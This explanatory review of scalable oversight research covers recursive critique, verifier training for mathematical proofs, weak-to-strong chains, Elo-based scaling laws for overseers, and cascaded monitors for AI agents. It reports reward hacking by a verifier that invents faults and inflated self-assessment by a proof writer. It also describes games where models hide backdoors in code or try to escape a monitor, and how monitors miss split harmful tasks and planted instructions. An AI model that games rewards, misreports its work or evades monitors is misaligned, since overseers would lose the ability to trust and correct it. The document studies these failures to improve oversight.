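It is less clear that judging became easier. People at higher levels had more to read but took no longer, and on the Chinese test the average time fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3. This fits the hypothesis, but people would also finish sooner if they accepted an answer that everyone before them had agreed on. Each judge could also read the question and solve it themselves, so the experiment doesn't cover the case that matters most for oversight, where the judge can't understand the original work.

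### People judging AI critiques

Wen and colleagues then chose harder questions, on which AI models did better than the participants. The questions came from the end of a school mathematics exam and from a test for English majors. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the answers and all the lower-level critiques, and a person gave the final judgment. The table shows how many of 64 questions people got right.

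| Questions and model | Person alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 28 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 28 | 44 | 45 | 42 |
| English, 7B | 22 | 38 | 43 | 41 |
| English, 72B | 22 | 43 | 41 | 46 |

The third level did worse than the second in three of the four settings. Across all four, people got 159 of 256 questions right when judging answers, 165 when judging critiques, and 164 at the third level. With only 64 questions per setting, a score can easily move six percentage points by chance, so these differences between levels mean little. The improvement over working alone is much too large to be chance.

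In 10 of 12 comparisons, people were also more accurate than the AI outputs they judged from one level down, and the average advantage was about four points. This is encouraging, since the same people did worse than the models when they worked alone. But the comparison was with the accuracy of a single output, and a person who reads two outputs can learn from their disagreements.

The choice of questions probably helped as well. Wen and colleagues removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because identical answers leave nothing to compare. But this also removed the mistakes that a model makes every time, which a second opinion from the same model won't reveal.

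### Models judging models

Extra levels of critique helped little when models did all the judging. Wen and colleagues tested several models on five benchmarks, averaging results over ten runs. In most cases, critiques at any level barely improved on the model's first answers, if at all.

On questions where a model's first answers were right less than 70% of the time, one critique usually helped. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with one level of critique, 35.2% with two and 35.9% with three. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 24.7% to 40.0% with one level but fell to 34.7% with two. Choosing questions by their low first scores tends to exaggerate the improvement, because some of those scores were low by chance.

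The next table shows how often each model's judgment was right, depending on whether the two pieces it was judging were right.

| The two pieces | Gemma, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | Qwen, levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% / 89.8% / 92.8% | 98.4% / 97.1% / 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% / 46.5% / 51.1% | 55.5% / 55.7% / 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% / 4.8% / 2.7% | 1.1% / 1.6% / 1.3% |

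Qwen almost always followed the two pieces when both were right, and almost never recovered when both were wrong. When they disagreed, it did little better than chance. Gemma recovered from two wrong answers about one time in 7 at the first level and one in 37 at the third.

A simple calculation shows why such a judge adds so little. Suppose the two pieces are right independently with probability a, and the judge always follows them when they agree. When they disagree, the judge picks the right one with probability t. The judge is then right with probability

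a + a(1 − a)(2t − 1).

With a = 70% and Qwen's first-level t of 55.5%, accuracy rises only to 72.3%. With t = 90%, it would rise to 86.8%. A perfect tie-breaker can add at most a(1 − a), which is 21 points at 70% accuracy and 9 points at 90%, so the possible gain shrinks as accuracy rises from level to level. If the two pieces share mistakes, they disagree less often and the gain shrinks further.

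These results come from small 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of how well current models judge. The protocol's structure is a more lasting problem, because a judge who compares two opinions has to redo the work if both are wrong.

### Ruling on one alleged error

A critique is easiest to judge when it names a specific mistake. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this to compare models on mathematics without an answer key. Eight models wrote 352 questions across 44 branches of mathematics and answered one another's. The model that wrote a question could object to an answer by, for example, giving a counterexample or pointing to faulty algebra. The two models could argue about the objection before a panel of other models ruled on it. If the panel members disagreed with one another, the case went to human experts, who spent about 90 hours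 on such rulings.

The weakest model, GPT-3.5, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, measured against the much stronger GPT-5.4. Yet GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5's verdicts on critiques. Across all eight models, agreement ranged from 88% to 96%, while the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. When each model in turn replaced the human experts, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed.

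This is good evidence that judging one alleged error can require much less skill than answering the question. But agreement can be high if most objections are obviously right or wrong. The ranking was also a fairly easy test, because the models differed so much in ability that even many wrong rulings would not have changed their order. In one printed example, a model conceded that it had confused two kinds of norm, and GPT-3.5 acknowledged the confusion but still ruled that the objection had failed.

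An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues checked pairs of surviving answers for contradictions, since two answers that contradict each other can't both be right. They found them in 4.2% of 3,779 pairs. The rate was 14–18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. This method can't detect a mistake that both answers share.

Marro and colleagues limit their claim to fields where a wrong answer contains an error that someone can check from a short extract. Their experiment also used only one level of ruling above the critique, so it supports Wen and colleagues' first hypothesis better than their second.

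### Checking a verifier's complaints

The most developed use of a second level is in training models to write mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek wanted to reward sound proofs, not just correct final answers. Human experts can't grade every proof during training, so the team trained a verifier to do it. The verifier reads a proof, lists any faults, and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal error.

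Experts scored a sample of proofs to provide the training data. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that its report has the right format. This reward has a loophole. If an expert gives a proof 0, the verifier earns the full reward by also giving 0, even if it invents the faults in its report.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a *meta-verifier*, a model that checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. They trained it on a set of the verifier's reports that experts had graded. They then made the verifier's reward the product of its marks for format, score and report quality, so a correct score supported only by invented faults gets no reward.

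With this change, the reports' average quality rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Part of the rise may therefore reflect quirks in how the meta-verifier rates reports, and independent ratings by experts would have been more convincing.

The proof writer also learned to assess its own work. Its reward was

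0.76 × (the proof's score) + 0.24 × (the accuracy of its self-assessment).

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. A wrong proof scores 0.24 if the self-assessment correctly describes the faults, and 0 if it rates the proof as fully correct. Without this incentive, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find the flaws.

### Why one extra level was enough

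As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and labelling new proofs by hand became slow. Shao and colleagues automated it as follows:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n separate times.
2. For every analysis that reports faults, the meta-verifier makes m separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score.
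4. If no analysis has a confirmed fault, the proof receives a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the data.

Shao and colleagues don't publish their values of n, m and k. Suppose, for example, that each analysis independently has a 10% chance of finding the fault in a bad proof and a 5% chance of reporting a false one in a good proof. With n = 64, at least one analysis finds the real fault in 99.9% of bad proofs, but 96% of good proofs also receive at least one false complaint. The extra analyses would be useless without a way to dismiss the false complaints.

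If each check by the meta-verifier wrongly confirms a false complaint 20% of the time, then with m = 9 and a majority vote, only about 6% of good proofs would still have a confirmed false complaint. The second level also adds relatively few calls, because it checks only complaints. A good proof receives about three false complaints on average, which need 29 checks on top of the 64 analyses. Checking each of those checks nine times would take another 259 calls. Requiring two confirmed complaints instead of one, or sending the doubtful cases to experts, would be simpler than adding this third level.

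The meta-verifier catches only false alarms, because it is instructed to accept any report that finds no faults, even if the proof has obvious ones. Catching missed faults depends on repeating the analysis many times, which works for faults that the verifier finds occasionally. If the verifier never finds a certain kind of fault, a proof with only that kind of fault receives a 1, and the next verifier is trained on that label.

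In the last two rounds of training, automatic labelling replaced the experts completely, and in spot checks the labels agreed well with experts' judgments. One extra level was enough partly because experts could still judge both levels, by scoring the proofs and by telling whether a reported fault was real. Shao and colleagues also say that models need fewer examples to learn to check reported faults than to learn to find faults. They did not test whether a third level would help.

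The finished system still needed a lot of checking to solve the hardest problems. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, which makes 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses and wrote a revised proof from every pair, for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. If each of the 512 new proofs in a round also gets 64 analyses, a full search takes about half a million analyses. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

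This search did not use the meta-verifier. The meta-verifier had improved the verifier and the labels during training, so it did not have to run again for each new problem.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Newer models still often reject a bad proof without finding what is wrong with it. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics, which experts had analysed in full. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. Across 11 models, the average gap between the two rates was 12 percentage points.

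Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the verifiers' reasons with the experts' analyses, and its grades agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. When it had to verify proofs without the experts' analyses, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. Judging a critique may therefore be easy mainly when the judge has a reliable analysis to compare it with, which an overseer of work beyond human ability would not have.

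Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier and measured the effect of rewarding it for good reasons. With this reward, the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejected rose from 67.3% to 72.1%, and the share of valid proofs that it accepted stayed about the same. The gain was modest, and the test had only 94 proofs. The combined score for both kinds of proof rose much more, from 66.4 to 79.1, when the team added about 1,200 examples of correct proofs to balance the training data. The score rose to 82.1 when a proof had to pass eight separate checks to be accepted.

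### Where critics get the truth

Several other projects from 2026 give critics an outside source of truth instead of adding levels of critique. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a small set of human critiques to train a helper model. The helper lists the points a good critique should cover and checks whether a judge model's critique covers them. After training, the judge works without the helper. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also extends human critiques to cases that no person has reviewed, and gives no credit for the reasoning if the verdict is wrong.

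*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs exactly, to label each step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Verifiers trained on these labels can then check such proofs without Lean. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a weak model's critique for training only if it is relevant and a stronger model reaches the correct answer after reading it. Both methods need something that people can check exactly, at least during training.

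Critics without such a source can worsen results. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) tested a small language model as a critic in an automated search for good machine-learning models. The search with the unchecked critic used the most computation and produced the worst result. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that stacking model judges has limited value because the judges share biases and those higher in the stack mostly check judgments for consistency rather than truth.

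### Sixteen votes instead of another level

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) builds on DeepSeek's method. The team's system, based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 30 out of 42 points on the 2026 Olympiad, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Checks on verifiers supplied 52,016 of the 414,890 examples in one stage of training, but the team dropped the reward for self-assessment. During the search, two differently trained versions of the model, RL and SFT, each judged a proof eight times, and the system accepted the proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks.

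Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 mostly difficult proofs, treating the verdicts of a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as correct.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 votes, RL version only | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| All 8 votes, SFT version only | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| All 16 votes, both versions | 1.1% | 81.3% |
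| At least 14 of 16 votes | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| At least 12 of 16 votes | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strict rule rejected four out of five correct proofs. This was sensible here because a rejected proof stayed in the pool for revision, whereas accepting a wrong one could end the search. So many false rejections would do much more harm if an overseer had to decide once about each piece of work. The competition run used 2.3 billion tokens and about 4,800 hours of graphics-processor time for six problems. It had found all the submitted proofs after using less than a third of each.

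Unanimous votes did not rule out shared mistakes. One accepted proof in the test relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a counterexample refuted its answer. Both versions had passed it in all 16 votes, and a third version passed it in another eight. In the competition, the system's verifiers and the separate jury both estimated a score of about 32, two points above the official score. The difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. Another level of judges drawn from similar models would probably have made the same mistake.

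## Chains of ever stronger overseers

A chain of overseers makes each level more capable than the last, rather than adding more critics of similar ability. People first check a model only slightly stronger than they are. If they trust it, that model checks a stronger one, which checks the next. Researchers call this bootstrapping or nested scalable oversight. People directly check only the first model, so a mistake there can undermine the whole chain.

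### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early version of such a chain. In ordinary reward modelling, which OpenAI used for its book summaries, an agent trains to earn high ratings from a model of human judgment. In recursive reward modelling, each trained agent helps people rate the next one. If the next agent is learning to write fantasy novels, for example, helper agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People train the helpers in the same way, on easier tasks.

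Like recursive critique, the proposal assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may be as hard as finding it. Asking for an explanation usually makes checking easier again.

Leike and colleagues' safety argument resembles a mathematical proof by induction. If people can make the first agent trustworthy, and each trustworthy agent helps enough to make the next one trustworthy, the whole chain is trustworthy. But induction requires every step to hold with certainty, and they leave open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next or whether training could dampen them. They also warn that if nobody assesses some aspect of the work, the new agent may develop it in an undesirable direction. One agent could therefore list things to assess,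 and another could look for omissions.

### Bootstrapping from weak labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested what a strong model learns from a weaker one. A small model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, making some mistakes. A larger model trained on those labels. The researchers measured the *performance gap recovered*:

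(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)/(ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches when it trains on correct answers. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means that it reaches the ceiling despite training on weak labels.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% when they were close in size to their supervisor, but almost nothing when the supervisor was one of the smallest models. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

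The chess results suggested taking several small steps. The small model labelled examples for a slightly larger one, and so on through two intermediate models to the largest. Accuracy on chess then kept rising with the size of the final model, whereas it had levelled off with a single step. In preliminary tests, the chain helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

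Burns and colleagues point out that on those other tasks, a larger difference in size between supervisor and student had not reduced the share of the gap recovered. A chain is useful only if one large step loses more than several small ones. The failure on preferences matters most for oversight, because developers use predicted preferences as the reward when training chatbots. Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, which a chain could pass on to every later model.

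### Later chains

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) describes a two-step test in which the strong model also had a conflicting goal. The researchers took the cases that the strong model judged correctly without this goal but misjudged with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these cases in which the strong model had the relevant knowledge and its supervisor did not. The score rose with the difference in ability between the two models. Adding an intermediate supervisor lowered the score and raised accuracy, but some of the problem remained. The models were small and older, and a high score doesn't show that a model meant to deceive anyone.

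*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) describes a longer chain, which ran from a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters to one of 14 billion, again on chess puzzles. At each step, a filter used the supervisor's internal activity to estimate which of its labels were right, and kept the ones it rated most reliable. The smallest model solved 6.9% of the puzzles, but about 95% of the labels the filter kept were right.

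| Training of the 14-billion-parameter model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One step from the smallest model, no filter | 38.1% |
| Chain, no filter | 39.1% |
| One step from the smallest model, with filter | 44.1% |
| One step from the 8-billion-parameter model, with filter | 46.1% |
| Chain, with filter | 48.2% |
| Correct answers | 40.0% |

The chain added four points with the filter and one without it. With the filter, it even beat training on the same number of correct answers, mainly because the filter selected examples that were better to learn from. But the filter had to learn from puzzles with known answers, so the experiment shows that a chain can work when people can tell at each step which labels are right. They couldn't do that for work beyond their understanding.

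Even a single step is hard to make reliable. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways for a small model to supervise a larger one. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance gap in a week by tuning earlier methods. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance.

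### Rating overseers like chess players

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, estimates the probability that a whole chain will succeed, which none of these experiments measures. It treats each step as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a usually stronger model, called Houdini, that tries to get past the Guard.

They rate the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the overseen model's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

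p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Fourteen language models played against one another, both as overseers and as overseen models. Each model received a separate rating for each role in each game. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time.

The researchers then compared these game ratings with a general rating, for which they used Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected three phases. A model below some general rating g₁ can't play the game properly, so its game rating stays at a low plateau. Above g₁, its game rating rises in a straight line:

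E(g) = E(g₁) + α(g − g₁).

The slope α is the number of game rating points gained per point of general rating. Above a second threshold, g₂, the model plays about as well as the game allows, and its rating plateaus. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are.

All three phases appeared in a simple test game, in which players take turns adding one to four to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. Some models with low general ratings didn't fit the curve well, perhaps because those ratings come from votes on chatbot answers, which partly reflect style. The curves for the oversight games include a plateau only where it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

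### Four oversight games

| Game | What the overseer must do | Overseer's rating as general rating rises | Overseen model's rating as general rating rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Rises faster | Rises |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | Rises | Stays about level |
| Backdoor Code | Tell whether a program contains hidden harmful behaviour | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
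| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | Rises | Stays mostly level |

In Mafia, five villagers play against one hidden opponent, and the survivors discuss whom to vote out. As models became more capable, they improved at both roles, but faster at detecting the opponent than at hiding. The team tested only this arrangement of players, and others could give different rates of improvement.

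In Debate, accuracy rose with the judge's ability but not with the debaters', as one might expect when equally capable debaters argue both sides. This held for three of the four question sets, but each set had only 20 questions. On the fourth, accuracy improved little with the ability of either the judge or the debaters.

In Backdoor Code, the overseen model alters a program so that it still passes its ordinary tests but misbehaves on a particular input. Overseers began with an advantage, and even the strongest overseen models barely won half of their games against the weakest overseers. But the overseen models' ratings rose much faster than the overseers'. More capable models more often made a change that worked, but their working changes were no harder to detect. Overseen models may therefore stop gaining on overseers once nearly all of their attempts work.

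Wargames is set at a fictional company that is close to building human-level AI. In each of five rounds, the overseen AI and its monitor choose actions, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens. After the last round, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped. As Engels and colleagues acknowledge, a model that can describe a clever escape might not be able to carry it out.

### From one step to a chain

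Suppose the first overseer and the final model differ by Δ_g points in general rating, and a developer divides this general gap into n equal steps. The domain gap, Δ_d, is the final model's rating as an overseen player minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. Let m_G and m_H be the slopes of the two roles, and set the first overseer's game rating to zero. At step j, counting from zero, the overseer's rating is

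G_j = j·m_G·Δ_g/n,

and the rating of the model it oversees is

H_j = Δ_d − m_H·Δ_g + (j + 1)·m_H·Δ_g/n.

The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step. If the steps are independent, its probability of success is the product of the individual win probabilities:

P(n) = p(G_0, H_0) × p(G_1, H_1) × … × p(G_(n−1), H_(n−1)).

If both slopes equal 1, the difference between the players is the same at every step, and the formula becomes

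P(n) = (1 + 10^((Δ_d − Δ_g + Δ_g/n)/400))^(−n).

If the general gap is 1,000 and the domain gap is 0, the first overseer and the final model are evenly matched in the game.

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 500 | 94.7% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 667 | 97.9% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 750 | 98.7% | 94.8% |
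| 6 | 833 | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| 7 | 857 | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| 20 | 950 | 99.6% | 91.9% |

With smaller steps, each overseer has a larger lead, but the chain has more opportunities to fail. Six steps are best here, because beyond that the small improvement at each step no longer makes up for the extra opportunity to fail.

When the overseer nearly always wins, the chance that the chain fails is roughly n times the chance that one step fails. This is proportional to n·10^(Δ_g/(400n)), which is smallest when

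n = Δ_g·ln 10/400.

For a gap of 1,000 points, this gives 5.8 steps, close to the exact answer of six. The best step size is about 174 points of general rating, whatever the total gap. Dividing a small gap doesn't help, however strongly the game favours the overseer. Two steps beat one only if the gap exceeds about 240 points.

The example strongly favors the overseer. With equal slopes and a domain gap of zero, an overseer facing a model of the same general ability leads by 1,000 points and wins 99.7% of the time. If the general gap grew to 2,000 in the same game, 11 or 12 steps would still succeed 90.6% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a single step. The chain's failure rate would roughly double as the gap doubled.

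Engels and colleagues also report that oversight gets easier as the general gap grows while the domain gap stays fixed. If the final model is generally more capable but no better at the game, models at every lower level must be worse at it, so the comparison is with a game that favours the overseer more. The finding therefore doesn't mean that stronger models are easier to oversee.

### When one step is best

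A chain with equal slopes works only if the overseer has an advantage over models of its own general ability. If they are evenly matched instead, and the total gap in general ability is 1,000, one step succeeds 0.32% of the time, two steps 0.28% and three steps 0.21%.

Let q be the odds against the overseer at each of n steps. The chain succeeds with probability 1/(1 + q)^n, and a single step across the whole gap succeeds with probability 1/(1 + q^n). For two or more steps, multiplying out (1 + q)^n gives 1 + q^n plus other positive terms, so the chain is always less likely to succeed than the single step. If the game favours the overseen model, the chain does worse still, because the overseer faces that disadvantage at every step.

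Unequal slopes can change how many steps are best. Suppose equally capable players are evenly matched at the start, but the overseer's slope is 2 and the overseen model's is 1. For the same gap of 1,000, six steps are best and succeed 8.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for one step. The chance of success is only 28% at the first step and 50% at the second, and although it reaches 98% at the last, stronger overseers later in the chain can't make up for an early failure.

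A chain also has no advantage if the overseen model's game rating doesn't depend on its general ability. An intermediate model would then be just as hard for the first overseer to beat as the final one, so the first overseer could oversee the final model directly. This limits how much chains can help in Debate and Wargames, where the overseen models' ratings hardly changed with general ability.

### Success across a gap of 400 points

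Using the fitted lines and the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate how often oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate does little better than the other games once chance is accounted for, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play in the other games almost never succeeds.

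The estimates fall further as the gap grows. In a blog post about *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the team says success quickly drops to nearly zero after a gap of about 1,000 points. In Debate, it approaches 50% instead. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps doesn't fall as the gap grows. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps, one step is best again because the overseen model's steeper slope gives it the advantage.

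For comparison, the paper cites an American safety standard for nuclear reactors that requires core damage to occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. If a chain had to fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, with equal slopes and a general gap of 1,000, the overseer would need a lead of about 2,080 points over equally capable models, even with the best number of steps. It would then lose to them only about once in 157,000 games.

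A developer might also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If a chain succeeds 95.2% of the time, as in the six-step example, there is about an even chance of at least one failure in 14 repetitions.

### How far to trust the estimates

Engels and colleagues measured only single steps, so no model that had passed a test went on to oversee another. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a span of 274 points, so even the 400-point estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data. Those estimates also depend on neither role reaching its high plateau. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and today's are much stronger.

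The formula multiplies the probabilities as if the steps were independent, but shared errors matter less here than in voting. In the six-step example, each step fails 0.8% of the time. By the union bound, the chain fails at most 4.9% of the time, however the failures are related. If the steps always failed together, the chain would fail only 0.8% of the time.

The greater danger is that a model can pass a test and still be a worse overseer than the fitted line predicts. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that models repeatedly trained on their own safe outputs became less safe over successive rounds, although the first model had seemed safe. The experiment didn't involve a weaker model overseeing a stronger one, but it suggests that small defects could build up along a chain without an obvious failure at any step.

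A small loss at each step can change the best number of steps. Suppose that undetected flaws take 50 points off an overseer's game rating for every step before it. In the earlier example, six steps would then succeed 89.3% of the time instead of 95.2%, and four would be best, at 91.8%. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that when a system changes the process that selects its successors, developers have to recheck the earlier guarantees. Nobody yet knows whether such guarantees can hold over long sequences of updates.

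Winning a game also doesn't make the losing model trustworthy. If an overseer finds a back door that the other model produced, somebody must still retrain that model before it can oversee anything, or else reject it. The estimates leave out this work and assume that it succeeds.

The models in the games deceived the overseer because the researchers told them to. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that the researchers left it out. A model that had learned to deceive during training might be much better at it. The researchers would have liked to train models to deceive, but many of those they tested were available only through their developers' services. Votes on chatbot answers are also an imperfect measure of ability, and a better measure could change the slopes.

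The calculation also leaves out the cost of each step, which requires an intermediate model and tests to establish that people can trust it. The models may not be the main expense. If each cost twice as much to train as the one before, all the intermediate models together would cost less than the final one. But the steps have to happen in order, like rounds of amplification.

Even a small penalty per step would shorten the best chain, because the last few steps add so little. In the original example, going from three steps to six raises the chance of success only from 93.8% to 95.2%. If each step took two months, the developer would wait an extra six months for that gain. If a step had to add at least one percentage point to be worthwhile, the developer would stop at four.

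*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that organisations may forgo oversight they are able to carry out because of the money or time it takes. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight methods in production, so nobody outside these companies knows what a step would cost.

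## Supervising and monitoring deployed agents

A monitor is a model or program that reads what a working AI agent does and raises an alarm or blocks an action. Anthropic has published costs and error rates for some of the monitors it runs in production, which makes them easier to assess than a chain of overseers. To limit the recurring cost of monitoring, developers can put monitors in series. A cheap monitor reads everything, a more expensive one reads only what the first flags, and a person reads what is still flagged after that.

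### Alarms in series and side by side

Suppose that agents take a million actions, ten of them harmful. The first monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones, producing nine real alarms and about 50,000 false ones. The second monitor reviews only these alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones, leaving about eight real alarms and 1,000 false ones for a person to check. At two minutes per alarm, the second monitor cuts the human work from about 1,670 hours to 34, but the share of harmful actions flagged for human review falls from 90% to 81%.

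Later monitors add little to the cost because few actions reach them. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the cost per action of the first monitor, the second monitor and the person. If the first monitor passes on a share f₁ of what it reads and the second a share f₂, the average cost per action is

c₁ + f₁c₂ + f₁f₂c₃.

A second monitor that costs ten times as much per action as the first adds only 50% to the cost of monitoring, because it reads one action in 20. The formula also gives the average delay if every action waits for its checks. If the first monitor takes half a second, the second five seconds and the person ten minutes, the average is about 1.35 seconds per action. The person accounts for 0.6 seconds of that, the largest share, despite reviewing only one action in a thousand.

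Misses compound because the person learns of a harmful action only if every monitor flags it. If each monitor catches 90% of harmful actions, the person learns of 73% with three monitors and 59% with five. These figures assume that the monitors' misses are independent. If the monitors all missed the same actions, the person would still learn of 90%.

Shared false alarms do more damage here, because whatever made a harmless action look suspicious to the first monitor may also mislead the second. Suppose the developer measured the second monitor's 2% false-alarm rate on ordinary actions. It would raise 20,000 false alarms on the full million actions, and in the worst case all of them are among the 50,000 that the first monitor passes on. The person would then have to review 20,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. A developer therefore needs to test each monitor on the alarms it will receive.

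Monitors can also work in parallel, where both read every action and an alarm from either goes to the person. With independent errors, the two monitors in the example would together catch 99% of harmful actions. But the false alarm rate would rise to 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. The person would receive about 69,000 alarms, and the two monitors would cost 11 times as much as the first alone, compared with 1.5 times in series. Misses shared by both monitors matter more in this arrangement, as they do in voting.

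### The cost of rereading

A monitor's cost depends heavily on how much of the agent's history it reads before each verdict. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give the cost of monitoring one task as

κ_in·Σ ℓ(V_t) + κ_out·N·Σ ℓ(o_t).

Both sums run over the points t at which the monitor gives a verdict. At each point, the monitor reads the text V_t and writes the text o_t, and ℓ is length in tokens. κ_in and κ_out are the prices of reading and writing a token, and N is the number of separate verdicts the monitor averages at each point.

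A monitor that looks only at the latest message reads each message once, which takes ℓ·m tokens for m messages of equal length ℓ. A monitor that rereads the whole history at every step reads the first message m times, the second m − 1 times, and so on, for a total of ℓ·m(m + 1)/2 tokens. With 100 messages of 300 tokens each, that is about 1.5 million tokens instead of 30,000, or 50 times as many. With 1,000 messages, it is 500 times as many. Rereading the history of a task ten times as long therefore takes about a hundred times as many tokens.

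The difference is usually smaller in practice. A monitor can be limited to judging the agent's own messages, and a provider can store the results of processing text the monitor has already read. The monitor could also read a summary of the history, but the summary might omit important details.

Monitors catch more harmful behavior when they reread the full history. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. In some, a user split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and in others the agent followed instructions contained in an email or other outside text. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. A monitor using the model Gemma 4 missed 22% of the split tasks and 18% of the cases with planted instructions when it saw one message at a time, compared with 6% and 0.3% when it saw the full history.

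The extra reading helped with planted instructions only when the monitor judged the agent's latest action. Another version read the same history but judged the intent of the whole conversation. Its false alarm rate never fell below 63%, because the harmless transcripts also contained planted instructions, which the agent had ignored.

Asking the monitors to reason step by step was a poor use of tokens. Gemma produced 49 to 80 times as many tokens and became only slightly better at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. Qwen3.6 produced 38 to 113 times as many and became slightly worse.

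### Miss rates and false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 10% is too high for most uses, and lowering it isn't always possible. Most of Pramod and colleagues' main monitors could reach 2% in only a minority of random splits of the data. One reason is that monitors often give the top score to many harmless transcripts. Another is that some scores are too coarse. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated suspicion in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and flagging everything rated 9 or above produced about 14% false alarms. Flagging only the 10s produced no false alarms but caught just 55% of the split tasks.

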